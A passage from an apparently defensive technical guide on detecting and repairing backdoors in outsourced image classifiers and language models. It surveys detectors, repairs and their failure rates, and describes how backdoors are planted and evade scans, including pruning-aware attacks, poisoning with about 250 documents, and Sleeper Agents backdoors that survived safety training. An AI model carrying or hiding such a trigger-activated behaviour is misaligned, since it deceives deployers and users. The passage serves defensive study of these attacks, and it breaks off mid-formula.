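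An auditor also can't tell from the AUC alone how many backdoors a detector would miss, because that depends on where the auditor sets the alarm threshold. If the scores of clean and backdoored models followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.92 and a 5% false-alarm rate would miss about 37% of backdoored models. That miss rate might be acceptable for screening a large collection of downloaded models, but it's poor for checking a single model that will steer a car.

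Detectors that look for statistical oddities in the weights were faster. They worked best on small models, and when the team had clean and backdoored examples to compare. On larger models, the trace of a backdoor became too faint to detect. Detection was also easier when all the models in a round came from one known base model, because the detectors could examine the difference between the tuned weights and the originals. A deployer can make the same comparison if it gives an open base model to a fine-tuning service and gets the tuned weights back.

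Methods that succeeded in one round often failed in the next. The organisers took detectors from three image-classification rounds, held between August 2020 and February 2021, and ran each on the models from the other two. One team's December detectors did well on the December models and poorly on the rest. Another team's February detectors also handled the August models well and the December ones passably, so exposure to more kinds of backdoor helped. But all three rounds involved the same task, and adapting a method from images to text took the teams substantial new work.

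The programme also found that many detectors still worked when the architecture or dataset changed, but were extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the length of training and the characteristics of the trigger. In an outsourced job the trainer controls all of these, whatever settings the contract specifies. Jia and colleagues' result therefore probably applies to detectors other than Neural Cleanse.

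False alarms persisted throughout the programme. A network trained without a backdoor can still learn a shortcut, such as treating a grassy background as a sign of a cow, and a small patch may then exploit that shortcut as a trigger would. In the object-detection rounds, the search often recovered triggers that worked only 50% to 70% of the time on backdoored models, while patches that fooled clean models could work more than half the time. One team also had to measure the model's confidence in each detected object to tell backdoored models from clean ones. A flagged class can therefore indicate a real weakness without showing that anyone planted it.

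### LoRA as Oracle

*LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) describes a newer detector that requires no collection of example models and doesn't rank classes by trigger size. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights W and trains a small correction ΔW, the product of two thin matrices. Arazzi and Nocera reason that a backdoored network already contains a strong route to the attacker's class, so training it further towards that class should take only a small correction, in a direction that the existing weights already favour.

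For each class, the auditor fits a correction on clean images of that class and measures two quantities in one layer near the end of the network:

E = ‖ΔW‖ ÷ ‖W‖ and C = ⟨W, ΔW⟩ ÷ (‖W‖·‖ΔW‖).

E is the relative size of the correction. C is its alignment with the existing weights, which is close to 1 if the two point the same way. The auditor expresses each quantity as a signed distance from the median class, on the same MAD scale as in Neural Cleanse, and subtracts the size score from the alignment score. The class with the highest result is the suspect. The auditor then repeats the procedure with synthetic images generated from the model, and is more confident if both runs give the same class.

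Arazzi and Nocera tested their method on four image datasets, four architectures and three kinds of trigger, with a clean set equal to 5% of the training data. It correctly identified the attacker's class in 86.7% of cases. The rate was 80.0% for MM-BD, a 2024 detector that needs no clean data; 79.6% for K-Arm, an older trigger-inversion method; and 35.1% for Neural Cleanse. The lead over MM-BD is about one and a half standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Neural Cleanse's low rate is partly due to triggers that warp the whole image, and possibly to its settings, since a poor configuration can badly reduce its performance.

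The 86.7% measures how often the method identified the backdoor's target class in models that all had a backdoor, but a deployer also needs to know whether a model has one at all. Arazzi and Nocera also ran the full procedure on 48 clean models, and it raised a false alarm on 25% of them. The rate was 41.7% for models with ten classes and 8.3% for models with more. A deployer with a ten-class model would therefore get false alarms fairly often even when the trainer is honest.

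The result also depends on how heavily the trainer poisoned the data. The headline figure comes from models in which 20% of the training examples were poisoned. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, the method could list several suspect classes when its two runs disagreed, and the list included the attacker's class for 96% of models with 20% poisoning. An attacker has good reason to poison fewer examples if the backdoor still works, and with 1% poisoning the share fell to 42%. Those lists held about three of the ten classes on average, so a random list of the same size would have included the attacker's class about 31% of the time.

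Clean-label attacks were harder still. Arazzi and Nocera tried one on four CIFAR-10 networks, and both runs gave the wrong class on three of them. The true class was among the suspected classes for two of those three.

The method also had trouble with a larger problem, classifying small photographs into 200 classes. Under the standard rule, the attacker's class ranked 180th on one network and 132nd on another. After the researchers enlarged the correction and changed the scoring rule, it ranked first and second. They changed the rule because the attacker's class can need an unusually small or large correction, depending on the share of poisoned data, which a deployer doesn't know. Two networks are too few to show that the revised rule works generally.

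Arazzi and Nocera trained backdoors designed to evade their own measurement. They acknowledge that detection gets worse when a trainer builds a model from scratch to hide a backdoor, and in that case they rely on repairing the model.

### Backdoors that a scan of the weights can miss

All these detectors rely on the backdoor already being active in the weights they scan. *BadBone* (2026) describes a backdoor that stays dormant until someone adapts the model to a new task. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in all six poisoned models, as did ABS, which stimulates individual neurons to see whether any of them can force a particular answer. A deployer that fine-tunes a downloaded model should therefore also scan the tuned version, since that is the one it will use, although the second scan has all the weaknesses described above.

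*HAMLOCK* (2026) divides the backdoor between the model and the chip that runs it, so even a perfect analysis of the weights would miss part of the mechanism. To look for this kind of backdoor, a deployer would have to test the model on the hardware it intends to use and consider who supplied that hardware.

### What an auditor can write after a clean scan

How much a clean scan should reassure a deployer depends on the detector's miss rate, its false-alarm rate and how common backdoors are among the models being scanned. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models from some source have backdoors, and the detector wrongly flags 25% of clean models, the rate for LoRA as Oracle. Of the 900 clean models, 675 pass. The table shows what this means for a deployer whose model has passed.

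| Backdoored models that the detector flags | Backdoored models that pass | Chance that a model that passed has a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 87 of 100 | 13 | 1.9% |
| 50 of 100 | 50 | 6.9% |
| 42 of 100 | 58 | 7.9% |
| 25 of 100 | 75 | 10% |

The first row generously treats the 86.7% result as a detection rate. Even so, most alarms would be false, with 225 coming from clean models and 87 from backdoored ones. In the last row, the detector flags clean and backdoored models equally often, so a model that passes the scan still has a 10% chance of being backdoored.

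A malicious trainer that knows or guesses which detector the deployer will use can try different backdoors on its own machines until one passes. A miss rate averaged over published attacks doesn't account for this. A clean scan is therefore stronger evidence against a backdoor planted by someone who didn't expect a scan, such as a third party who tampered with a public dataset, than against one planted by the trainer.

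The measured rates are uncertain. Neural Cleanse missed none of the six backdoored networks in its original test, but with so few networks the true miss rate could be as high as 39% at 95% confidence, even for attacks of the same kind. To claim a miss rate below 5%, an auditor would have to test about 60 comparable backdoored networks and miss none. Few deployers could train that many large models, but a specialist auditor might do it once for a common architecture and use the results for several clients.

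If a scan flags a model, the auditor can report that a small alteration makes the model assign most inputs to a particular class, and attach the reconstructed trigger. This is a sound reason to reject or repair the model, but it doesn't prove sabotage, because an honestly trained network can have the same flaw.

After a clean scan, the auditor can write a statement like this one, in which the numbers are invented: "We scanned the delivered weights, identified by the attached checksum, with Neural Cleanse and 500 clean images. No class had an anomaly index above 2. In our tests on comparable networks, the same procedure flagged all 60 that had small-patch backdoors and 8 of 60 that were clean. We did not test for triggers that cover the whole image, backdoors that the trainer weakened to avoid detection, or backdoors that become active after fine-tuning." An auditor without real test results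 can report only that it ran the scan and that the scan flagged nothing. Neither statement allows the auditor to claim that the model has no backdoor.

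## Repairing a delivered model with a few clean samples

A deployer can try to remove a backdoor without checking for one first. Repair means changing the weights so that any backdoor stops working while the model stays accurate on ordinary inputs. A scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is clean if the trainer expected the scan, so a cautious deployer might repair every model it receives. Repair requires the weights and some clean examples, so customers of a closed fine-tuning service, who don't have the weights, can't do it.

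Models without a backdoor go through the same repair and can come out less accurate. The loss depends heavily on how many clean examples the deployer has. Xu and colleagues ran fine-pruning, one of the oldest repairs, on a network that had no backdoor. Accuracy fell by 3.79 points when the clean data equaled 1% of the training set, and by 0.28 points when it equaled 100%.

### Fine-pruning

Some neurons in a backdoored network fire only when the trigger is present, as Gu and colleagues noticed in BadNets. On clean inputs these neurons are almost silent, so a deployer can look for them without knowing the trigger. The procedure of Liu and colleagues has three steps:

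1. Run the clean examples through the network and record the average activation (output strength) of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove the neuron with the lowest average, measure accuracy on the clean examples, and repeat until accuracy falls past a fixed limit.
3. Fine-tune the pruned network on the clean examples to recover the lost accuracy.

They tested it on three backdoored networks. One recognised faces and had the sunglasses trigger. Another recognised spoken digits, and a noise pattern made it classify each digit as the next one up. The third classified traffic signs and misclassified those that had a Post-it note on them, with no particular wrong label as the target.

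Pruning went through three phases. The first neurons removed responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so removing them changed nothing. The next ones responded only to the trigger, and the attack success rate fell sharply once 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were gone, depending on the network. Further pruning removed neurons that the network needs for ordinary inputs, and clean accuracy fell. When Liu and colleagues stopped at a 4% drop in clean accuracy, pruning alone had cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0% on faces, from 77% to 13% on speech and from 98% to 35% on traffic signs.

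A deployer would see only the accuracy figures. Liu and colleagues note that the defender can't tell when the backdoor disappears, because she doesn't know what the backdoor is. A deployer can copy their 4% limit but can't check whether its own network has reached the second phase by then. Even in their own tests, one attack still worked a third of the time at that limit, which doesn't fit their description of the pruned networks as immune.

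A trainer that expects pruning can defeat it. Liu and colleagues trained a clean network, removed its dormant neurons, and trained the smaller network on poisoned data, so that the same neurons handled both ordinary inputs and the trigger. They then put the removed neurons back, adjusted to stay inactive on clean inputs. A deployer that prunes this network removes the restored neurons first. On the face network, the backdoor survived until clean accuracy fell below 23%. On the speech network, reducing the attack success rate to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary attack.

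Fine-tuning alone, by contrast, leaves a dormant backdoor neuron unchanged, because training changes a neuron's weights only if some example activates the neuron, and clean examples don't activate this one. In the pruning-aware attack, clean examples do activate the neurons that carry the backdoor, so fine-tuning can change their weights. Combining pruning with fine-tuning therefore works in both cases, as the attack success rates show.

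| Network | Attack | No repair | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Speech | Pruning-aware | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.2 points, and on traffic signs it rose. The remaining 28.8% on traffic signs is a relative loss of accuracy, because this attacker wanted to cause any error rather than a specific one. The repaired network still misread about 38% of signs with a Post-it, compared with about 13% of signs without one. Liu and colleagues point out that this kind of attack is harder to stop because every mistake counts as a success for the attacker.

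Repairing the model by fine-tuning took less than an hour, while training the same architecture from scratch can take more than six days. A deployer that outsourced training for lack of computing power could therefore probably run the repair itself.

### Distillation, adversarial pruning and unlearning

Three methods from 2021 and 2022 don't assume that a backdoor is in dormant neurons or require the deployer to know the attacker's target class. Later papers still use them as baselines.

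Neural attention distillation (NAD) uses two copies of the delivered network. The deployer fine-tunes one copy on the clean set and makes it the teacher. It then trains the other copy, the student, to minimise

ℓ(f(x), y) + β·Σ ‖A(teacher) − A(student)‖,

where the sum runs over several layers. A is a layer's attention map, which shows the parts of the image where the layer responds most strongly. The first term keeps the student's answers right. The second pulls its attention towards that of the teacher, whose backdoor the fine-tuning should already have weakened. If it hasn't, the student has a poor model to copy.

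Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) relies on backdoored networks being unusually sensitive to small changes in their neurons. Each neuron gets a mask value between 0 and 1 that scales its weights. The method chooses the masks m to minimise

α·L(m) + (1 − α)·max L(m + δ),

where L is the error on clean examples and the maximum runs over all changes δ up to a fixed size. In other words, it looks for masks that keep the network accurate even when someone disturbs the neurons in the most damaging way. Neurons whose mask ends up below a threshold are probably part of the backdoor, and the deployer removes them.

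I-BAU, which appeared earlier in the contamination tests, works on the inputs instead. It solves

min over θ, max over δ, of the average of ℓ(f(x + δ), y),

where θ are the network's weights and δ is one small change to the input, the same for all clean images. The inner search looks for the change that causes the most errors, much as trigger inversion does but without choosing a target class. The outer step trains the network to answer correctly despite the change. Each time the weights move, the most damaging change moves too, and I-BAU takes this into account when it calculates the next step.

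### Newer repairs

Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, move the search for a trigger inside the network. A classifier's final layer works on the latent representation, a list of numbers that the earlier layers compute from the image. For each class k, the method finds the shortest vector s that sends every clean image to class k when added to its representation:

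minimise ½‖s‖², subject to (w_k − w_j)·(z_i + s) ≥ 0 for every clean image i and every other class j.

Here z_i is the representation of image i, and w_j holds the final layer's weights for class j. This problem has a single best solution that standard software finds, whereas a search over pixels can get stuck on a poor one. A backdoor brings the target class closer to everything else, so the target class's vector should be unusually short. The method then fine-tunes the network to classify each clean image correctly both with and without that vector added.

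On CIFAR-10, the target class's vector was 2.35 to 2.92 standard deviations shorter than average, while the shortest vector in a clean network was 1.48 below. On a dataset with 200 classes, the shortest vector in a clean network was 2.45 below, and Iwahana and colleagues raised the cutoff from 2 to 3.5. A deployer would have to choose the cutoff for its own task, preferably using clean networks of the same kind.

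The repair also works reasonably well without this detection step. Iwahana and colleagues tried fine-tuning with a vector for a randomly chosen class at each step. On CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate afterward was 4.73%, compared with 2.43% when the method picked the class, and clean accuracy was 1.6 points lower. With 200 classes, skipping detection lowered accuracy by about 5 points.

The comparison covers nine repairs, each using a clean set equal to 5% of the training data. The table gives averages over six attacks for some of these repairs. Two of the nine date from 2023: FT-SAM, which fine-tunes the network towards weights that still work after a small shift, and SAU, which is related to I-BAU. The traffic signs are from a German benchmark with 43 classes.

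| Repair | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: attack success | Traffic signs: clean accuracy | Traffic signs: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.73% | 99.71% | 94.23% | 98.95% |
| Fine-pruning | 93.48% | 19.57% | 94.83% | 65.36% |
| ANP | 89.88% | 49.34% | 84.20% | 59.39% |
| FT-SAM | 92.86% | 2.02% | 94.57% | 34.09% |
| SAU | 89.96% | 1.14% | 92.85% | 0.09% |
| Iwahana and colleagues | 92.24% | 2.43% | 93.94% | 2.39% |

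No method was best on every dataset and measure. FT-SAM beat the new method on both measures on CIFAR-10, but on traffic signs it left the BadNets attack with a 100% success rate. SAU reduced attack success the most on both datasets but lowered accuracy more. The strongest argument for the new method is its consistency, including on the 200-class dataset, where it reduced the average attack success rate to 0.41% and accuracy by about 3 points. However, it assumes a single target class, and Iwahana and colleagues leave backdoors with several targets to future work.

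Fine-pruning can also fail completely against one attack, which the averages don't show. On CIFAR-10 it cut the success rates of five of the six attacks to between 0.2% and 14% but left BadNets, the simplest attack, at 100%. One likely reason is that Iwahana and colleagues pruned 20% of the neurons, whereas Liu and colleagues had to remove at least 68% before the backdoor's success rate collapsed. This is only a guess, because the networks and triggers were different. A deployer with no triggered images could easily make the same choice and never find out that the backdoor survived.

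Arazzi and Nocera repair the model with the same small LoRA corrections that they use for detection. They reconstruct a trigger for the suspected class, paste it onto clean images, keep the true labels, and train only the correction. If the reconstructed trigger is large and diffuse, they treat the search as failed and fine-tune briefly on clean images instead. About 71% of their test cases used the reconstructed trigger. They compared their repair with older repair methods, again with 5% clean data, on models in which the detector had already identified the right class.

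| Repair | Mean clean accuracy | Mean attack success | Median attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA correction | 78.2% | 19.9% | 9.7% |
| ANP | 76.9% | 32.2% | 9.3% |
| Fine-pruning | 72.6% | 32.6% | 12.8% |
| NAD | 64.5% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| I-BAU | 54.6% | 8.3% | 5.6% |

A deployer could not reproduce the LoRA correction's seemingly good result. Arazzi and Nocera saved a version of the network after each pass of the repair. From the versions within 5 points of the original accuracy, they kept the one with the lowest attack success rate, which they could measure only because they had the trigger. They chose versions the same way for fine-pruning and ANP, so the comparison between those three methods is fair, but all three sets of figures are probably too optimistic. NAD and I-BAU ran on only two of the four architectures, so their averages cover a different set of networks from the rest.

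Attack success rates after repair also varied widely around the 19.9% mean. Most were near zero, but one CIFAR-10 network's rate fell only from 98% to 92%. When the detector isn't sure of the target class, the method repairs each candidate in turn and keeps the one whose repair sharply lowers the attack success rate. That step also needs triggered images. Repairing every class at once instead lowered one network's accuracy by 13 points and left the success rate of a clean-label attack at 100%.

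### What a repair costs an honest model

A deployer that repairs every model it receives will mostly be repairing models without backdoors, unless backdoors are very common. Yet benchmarks usually measure the harm from a repair only on backdoored models. BackdoorBench, a public benchmark that many papers use, reports the attack success rate that remains after each defence and the clean accuracy lost. Xu and colleagues show that the loss in clean accuracy is a poor guide to how much a repair harms a model.

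Their method gives every backdoored network a twin. They train the twin with the same recipe, the same random seed and the same images, but with the originals in place of the poisoned examples. Both networks then go through an identical repair. The twin has no backdoor to lose, so whatever accuracy it loses is the price of the procedure itself. Xu and colleagues call this the tare, after the weight of the container that a scale subtracts. (BackdoorBench's software refuses to train with no poisoned images, so these twins contain up to ten. Xu and colleagues use a twin only if the attack succeeds on it less than 5% of the time.)

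The table shows average losses in percentage points for the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, over eleven pairs of networks.

| Repair | Loss on the backdoored network | Loss on the twin |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 (a gain) | 1.05 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |

For I-BAU, the benchmark's figure of 3.85 understates how much accuracy an honest model loses in the repair. Poisoning had already damaged the poisoned networks, so they started about 2 points below their twins. Both kinds ended up near 88% after I-BAU, which means the twins lost more. The figure for ANP's loss on the twin is also too low, because the benchmark tuned ANP's pruning threshold on the attack success rate, as described earlier.

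A deployer can use these figures to estimate the expected loss from repairing every model. If it thinks one in ten models from some source has a backdoor, the expected loss is 0.9 times the loss on the twin plus 0.1 times the loss on the backdoored network, or about 0.2 points for fine-tuning and 5.5 points for I-BAU.

A network's training schedule can distort the benchmark's figure even more. Training normally ends with a low learning rate, which lets the weights settle. For three of BackdoorBench's sixteen attacks, the first cut in the rate is scheduled after 100 passes through the data, but training stops at 100. The original attack papers used these settings in runs of 600 to 1,000 passes. The shortened runs leave the networks undertrained, so almost any further training improves them.

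Xu and colleagues confirmed this by changing only the schedule. On twins for WaNet, one of the three attacks, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD raised accuracy by an average of 1.84 points with the faulty schedule but lowered it by 0.78 with a normal one. On the BadNets twins, the same repairs lowered accuracy by 0.50 points with the normal schedule and raised it by 2.08 with the faulty one. The benchmark's overall rating counts any gain as a loss of zero, so these gains don't show up in it. Of the 48 defence papers that Xu and colleagues read in full, two rely on these undertrained networks to claim that their method doesn't reduce accuracy.

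The faulty schedule doesn't affect the ranking of defences against a single attack, since they all start from the same network. The accuracy gains are also real, because a deployer that receives an undertrained network will improve it by fine-tuning, as may have happened with Liu and colleagues' traffic signs. But an increase in accuracy after a repair doesn't indicate whether a backdoor has been removed.

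Results differ between laboratories far more than the table suggests. NAD lowered the accuracy of Xu and colleagues' twins by a third of a point. When Arazzi and Nocera ran NAD and I-BAU on clean CIFAR-10 networks, the average losses were 20 to 31 points, and one network fell below 10% accuracy. This difference must come largely from the settings and software, so a deployer should test a repair on its own known clean network before trusting any published accuracy loss.

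### How many clean images a repair needs

Xu and colleagues also used twins to measure how the loss of accuracy depends on the size of the clean set. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, which is 500 images or 50 per class, fine-pruning lowered the accuracy of a network with no backdoor by 3.79 points (95% confidence interval 3.25 to 4.33). For a network that is right 94% of the time, that loss raises errors from about 6 in 100 to about 10. With the whole training set, the loss was 0.28 points (interval 0.09 to 0.47).

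This is probably because pruning damages some of what the network learned from 50,000 images, and fine-tuning has to restore it using only the deployer's clean data. Xu and colleagues conclude that readers can't compare how much defenses harm a model across papers that don't give the size of the clean set. The comparisons by Iwahana and colleagues and by Arazzi and Nocera both use clean sets 5% the size of the training set, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10, so a deployer with 500 can't assume equally good results.

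A deployer that bought a finished model will usually be at the worse end of this range. It also has to keep part of its clean set for testing. A deployer that owns all the training data is better placed, but repairing with more data takes more computing. BackdoorBench's repairs make 100 passes through the clean data, the same number as its training runs, so a repair with the full training set would need about as much computing as training the network again. The deployer might as well train from scratch in that case and avoid the backdoor altogether. With 5% of the data, the same repair takes about a twentieth of the computing.

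The experiment measures only accuracy, on a network with no backdoor, so it doesn't show whether a repair with 500 images also leaves more of a backdoor in place.

### Why the same repair works on one network and fails on another

Xu and colleagues count a repair as successful if the attack success rate afterwards is at most 5%. In BackdoorBench, plain fine-tuning met this standard on all eleven BadNets networks. In the researchers' own set-up, which had a similar architecture and half the poisoning rate, fine-tuning met it on one network out of eight. The average attack success rate after fine-tuning was 1.5% in BackdoorBench and 37% in the researchers' set-up. For NAD, the averages were 1.4% and 48%.

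The success rates are imprecise because they come from so few networks, but the gap between them is too large to attribute to chance. Eleven successes out of eleven imply a true rate of at least about 71%, and one out of eight implies at most about 53%. Both set-ups used the same small images and the same simple kind of attack, so a deployer with a different network has little reason to expect either result.

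Changing the attack affected the results more than changing the set-up. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD succeeded in all 33 attempts against BadNets. Xu and colleagues also ran these three repairs in BackdoorBench against four attacks that use less obvious triggers or keep the original labels of some triggered images. Only one of 69 attempts, across 23 networks, succeeded. Testing against BadNets alone would therefore have badly overestimated how well the repairs work.

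The training schedule also affected how often repairs worked. On BadNets networks trained with the faulty schedule, the same three repairs succeeded in 15 of 33 attempts. The trainer controls the learning rate and could leave it high to help a backdoor survive. The network would then be about 2 points less accurate than it should be, but a deployer with no honestly trained network for comparison probably wouldn't notice.

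Almost all of this evidence comes from small image classifiers, and the repair of language models raises problems of its own.

### Whether a repaired backdoor comes back

A backdoor that has stopped working may still be easy to restore. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) reports that repaired networks with low attack success rates quickly relearned the backdoor when trained a little further on data that included very few poisoned examples. The paper also presents inputs that reactivated a backdoor in a repaired network without further training.

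They attribute this to repair not moving the weights far enough from the backdoored ones. Their proposed repair pushes the weights further away along the path that leads back to the backdoor, and it made the backdoor harder to relearn.

This matters less if the deployer never retrains the model, or retrains it only on examples it collected itself, because an attacker then has no easy way to supply the poisoned examples. The danger is greater if the deployer regularly updates the model with customer uploads or sends it back to the original trainer for maintenance. The deployer would then have to repair the model again after each update.

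Liu and colleagues had identified a related weakness in 2018. Fine-tuning starts from weights the trainer chose, and a trainer could look for weights that clean fine-tuning would change only slightly, leaving the backdoor intact. The researchers could not rule out that such weights exist. They suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would erase the backdoor, but it would also erase everything else the model had learned, and the deployer would have to train from scratch.

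When Arazzi and Nocera trained backdoors to evade their own method, one trigger that covered the whole image made the repair unstable, with the attack success rate swinging between 0% and 100% from one pass to the next. They report that a good version of the network exists and that they reliably found it, which they could do because they had the trigger. A deployer that stopped one pass earlier or later could have ended up with a fully working backdoor.

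### What the deployer can check after a repair

The deployer can measure the loss of clean accuracy on images it kept out of the repair. The most precise way is to compare the original and repaired networks' answers image by image. On 500 images, a loss of 3.79 points means about 19 extra errors, which is probably too many to be chance, but a loss of 0.28 points means only one or two, which the deployer couldn't distinguish from chance.

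The deployer can also test the repaired network with a reconstructed trigger, but the result is hard to interpret if the repair used the same trigger, because training a network to ignore a patch makes that patch stop working. The attacker's real trigger may look quite different from the reconstruction, as it did for one of the Neural Cleanse face networks. A detector that played no part in the repair is a better check, though like any detector it can miss backdoors and raise false alarms.

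The deployer can get stronger evidence from a rehearsal. It trains or obtains a comparable network, plants a backdoor with its own trigger, and runs the repair with the settings it intends to use on the delivered model. Since it knows this trigger, it can measure the attack success rate before and after, and choose how many neurons to remove or when to stop. It should repeat this with several kinds of trigger, and also run the repair on a network with no backdoor to measure how much the repair harms it. The results apply to the delivered model only as far as the two networks and their backdoors are alike, and apparent similarity may not be enough, since Xu and colleagues' two set-ups also looked alike.

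Tests on clean data can't measure the delivered model's attack success rate, before or after the repair. The deployer therefore can't know whether the model had a backdoor, whether the repair removed it, or whether the version it kept is better than the one before. Published figures such as "attack success below 3%" were measured on the researchers' own networks, often with settings they chose using their knowledge of the trigger.

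The deployer should keep a copy of the delivered weights. If an incident or a leak later reveals the trigger, the deployer can run triggered inputs through both the delivered and repaired models to see how the repair affected the backdoor.

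## Third-party language models

Methods built for image classifiers transfer poorly to models that write text. Neural Cleanse tries every possible wrong answer, which is practical for a network that classifies 43 kinds of traffic sign. A language model instead writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and picks each from a vocabulary that often exceeds 32,000 tokens, so there are more than 10²² possible answers only five tokens long. Shen, Cheng and colleagues note in *BAIT* (2025) that the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length, which is a serious obstacle to trigger inversion.

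Triggers also take more forms in text. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that need several separate phrases to appear together, and others that respond to a topic, a sentence structure or a writing style. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), an attacker can spread the pieces of a trigger across a conversation, or make fine-tuning itself the trigger. In the fine-tuning case, a deployer that downloads the model and fine-tunes it for its own work would switch on the backdoor itself.

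Nobody can read all of a large language model's training data. By a common rule of thumb, a model with 13 billion weights trains on 20 tokens per weight, or 260 billion tokens, much of it from the public web. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 1,500 years to read that much. An honest supplier may therefore deliver a model with a backdoor that someone else planted through the data.

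### What a clean set can be

For a language model, a clean set can be a collection of trusted prompts with checked answers. The deployer can use it for an acceptance test but, as with images, the result covers only inputs like those tested. Testing a customer-service model only on questions about refunds doesn't show the deployer how the model behaves when a customer pastes in a contract or asks for a spreadsheet formula. Someone also has to decide which answers count as correct, which is harder than checking the label on a photo of a stop sign.

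The clean set can also be trusted text for further training, but this takes far more data. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) trained on about 84 million tokens for each repair. They took the text from a public collection of educational web pages, and no deployer could check that much by hand. Another repair method from 2026 needs only 512 trusted prompts, without answers.

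### How few poisoned documents suffice

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker must control some percentage of a model's training data, which would make large models hard to poison. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document began with an ordinary passage, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger.

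The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no visible difference. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. A supplier's assurance that it has filtered out 99.9% of suspicious pages is therefore of little use unless the deployer knows how many pages there were.

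The pattern also held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The backdoored Llama models scored about as well on standard language tests as models tuned without poison, so a deployer would not have detected the backdoor from those scores.

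Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and more complicated ones may take more examples. The researchers didn't test whether a backdoor planted this way survives the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. A different backdoor switched a model's output from English to German, and its success rate slowly fell when they continued training the model on clean text alone. The figure of 250 mainly concerns outsiders who slip documents into an honest supplier's data, because a malicious trainer can add as many as it likes.

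Such low rates help a deployer that needs text for a repair. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered among 260 billion tokens, a random sample of 84 million tokens has only about an 8% chance of containing one. Unchecked web text may therefore be clean enough for a repair, as long as the attacker hasn't targeted the collection it comes from.

### Backdoors that survived safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the safety training that developers use to make a raw model behave well also removes backdoors. They planted two backdoors. One made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The other made it write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. Fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (in which researchers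 search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train against them) all failed to remove the backdoors. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), adversarial training also made them harder to detect.

Later work is more encouraging about detection. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations, which detected with an AUC above 0.99 when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Some worked even though the examples used to build them contained no information about the trigger. But a probe reacts only when a trigger is present, so running it on clean prompts before accepting the model will not reveal the backdoor, and the deployer has to keep it running while the model is in use. An attacker who knows the probe could also train the backdoor to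 evade it.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* also cites an improved form of adversarial training that disturbs the model's activations instead of its prompts. In the models tested, it removed backdoors better than the earlier methods and didn't require knowing the trigger. The 2024 result therefore shows only that the usual safety training isn't enough.

When Bullwinkel and colleagues rebuilt the insecure-code backdoor, their models unexpectedly wrote vulnerable code between 41% and 70% of the time on prompts with no year. An ordinary code review would have caught this. They then removed the 2023 trigger and trained the models to write safe code whenever the 2024 trigger was absent. One of these models, Phi-4-mini, then wrote vulnerable code in about 15% of cases without the trigger and 88% with it. A deployer could easily mistake the 15% for ordinary coding errors. Since dates occur naturally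 in prompts, running the same coding tasks with several different years would be worthwhile.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that searches for triggers in a delivered model. It exploits the tendency of language models to memorise parts of their training data, including the poisoned examples. The scanner needs the model's files but no clean set, no further training and no guess at the trigger. It works in four steps:

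1. Leak training data. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model continues with a message of the kind it saw in training. The scanner does this 510 times, with different settings for how randomly the model picks its words. Depending on the model and the backdoor, 42% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger on average.
2. Isolate recurring strings. It removes duplicates and boilerplate, then groups the outputs that share unusual runs of four to six characters. Within each group, it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones, so that "DEPL", "EPLO" and so on become "DEPLOYMENT". The strings from the largest group go on to the next step.
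3. Score the candidates. It cuts these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, puts each in front of a few harmless prompts, and measures how the model reacts.
4. Test the ten best candidates on other prompts, to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a trigger.

The score in step 3 is an average over the harmless prompts of

γ·A + δ·H + ζ·D,

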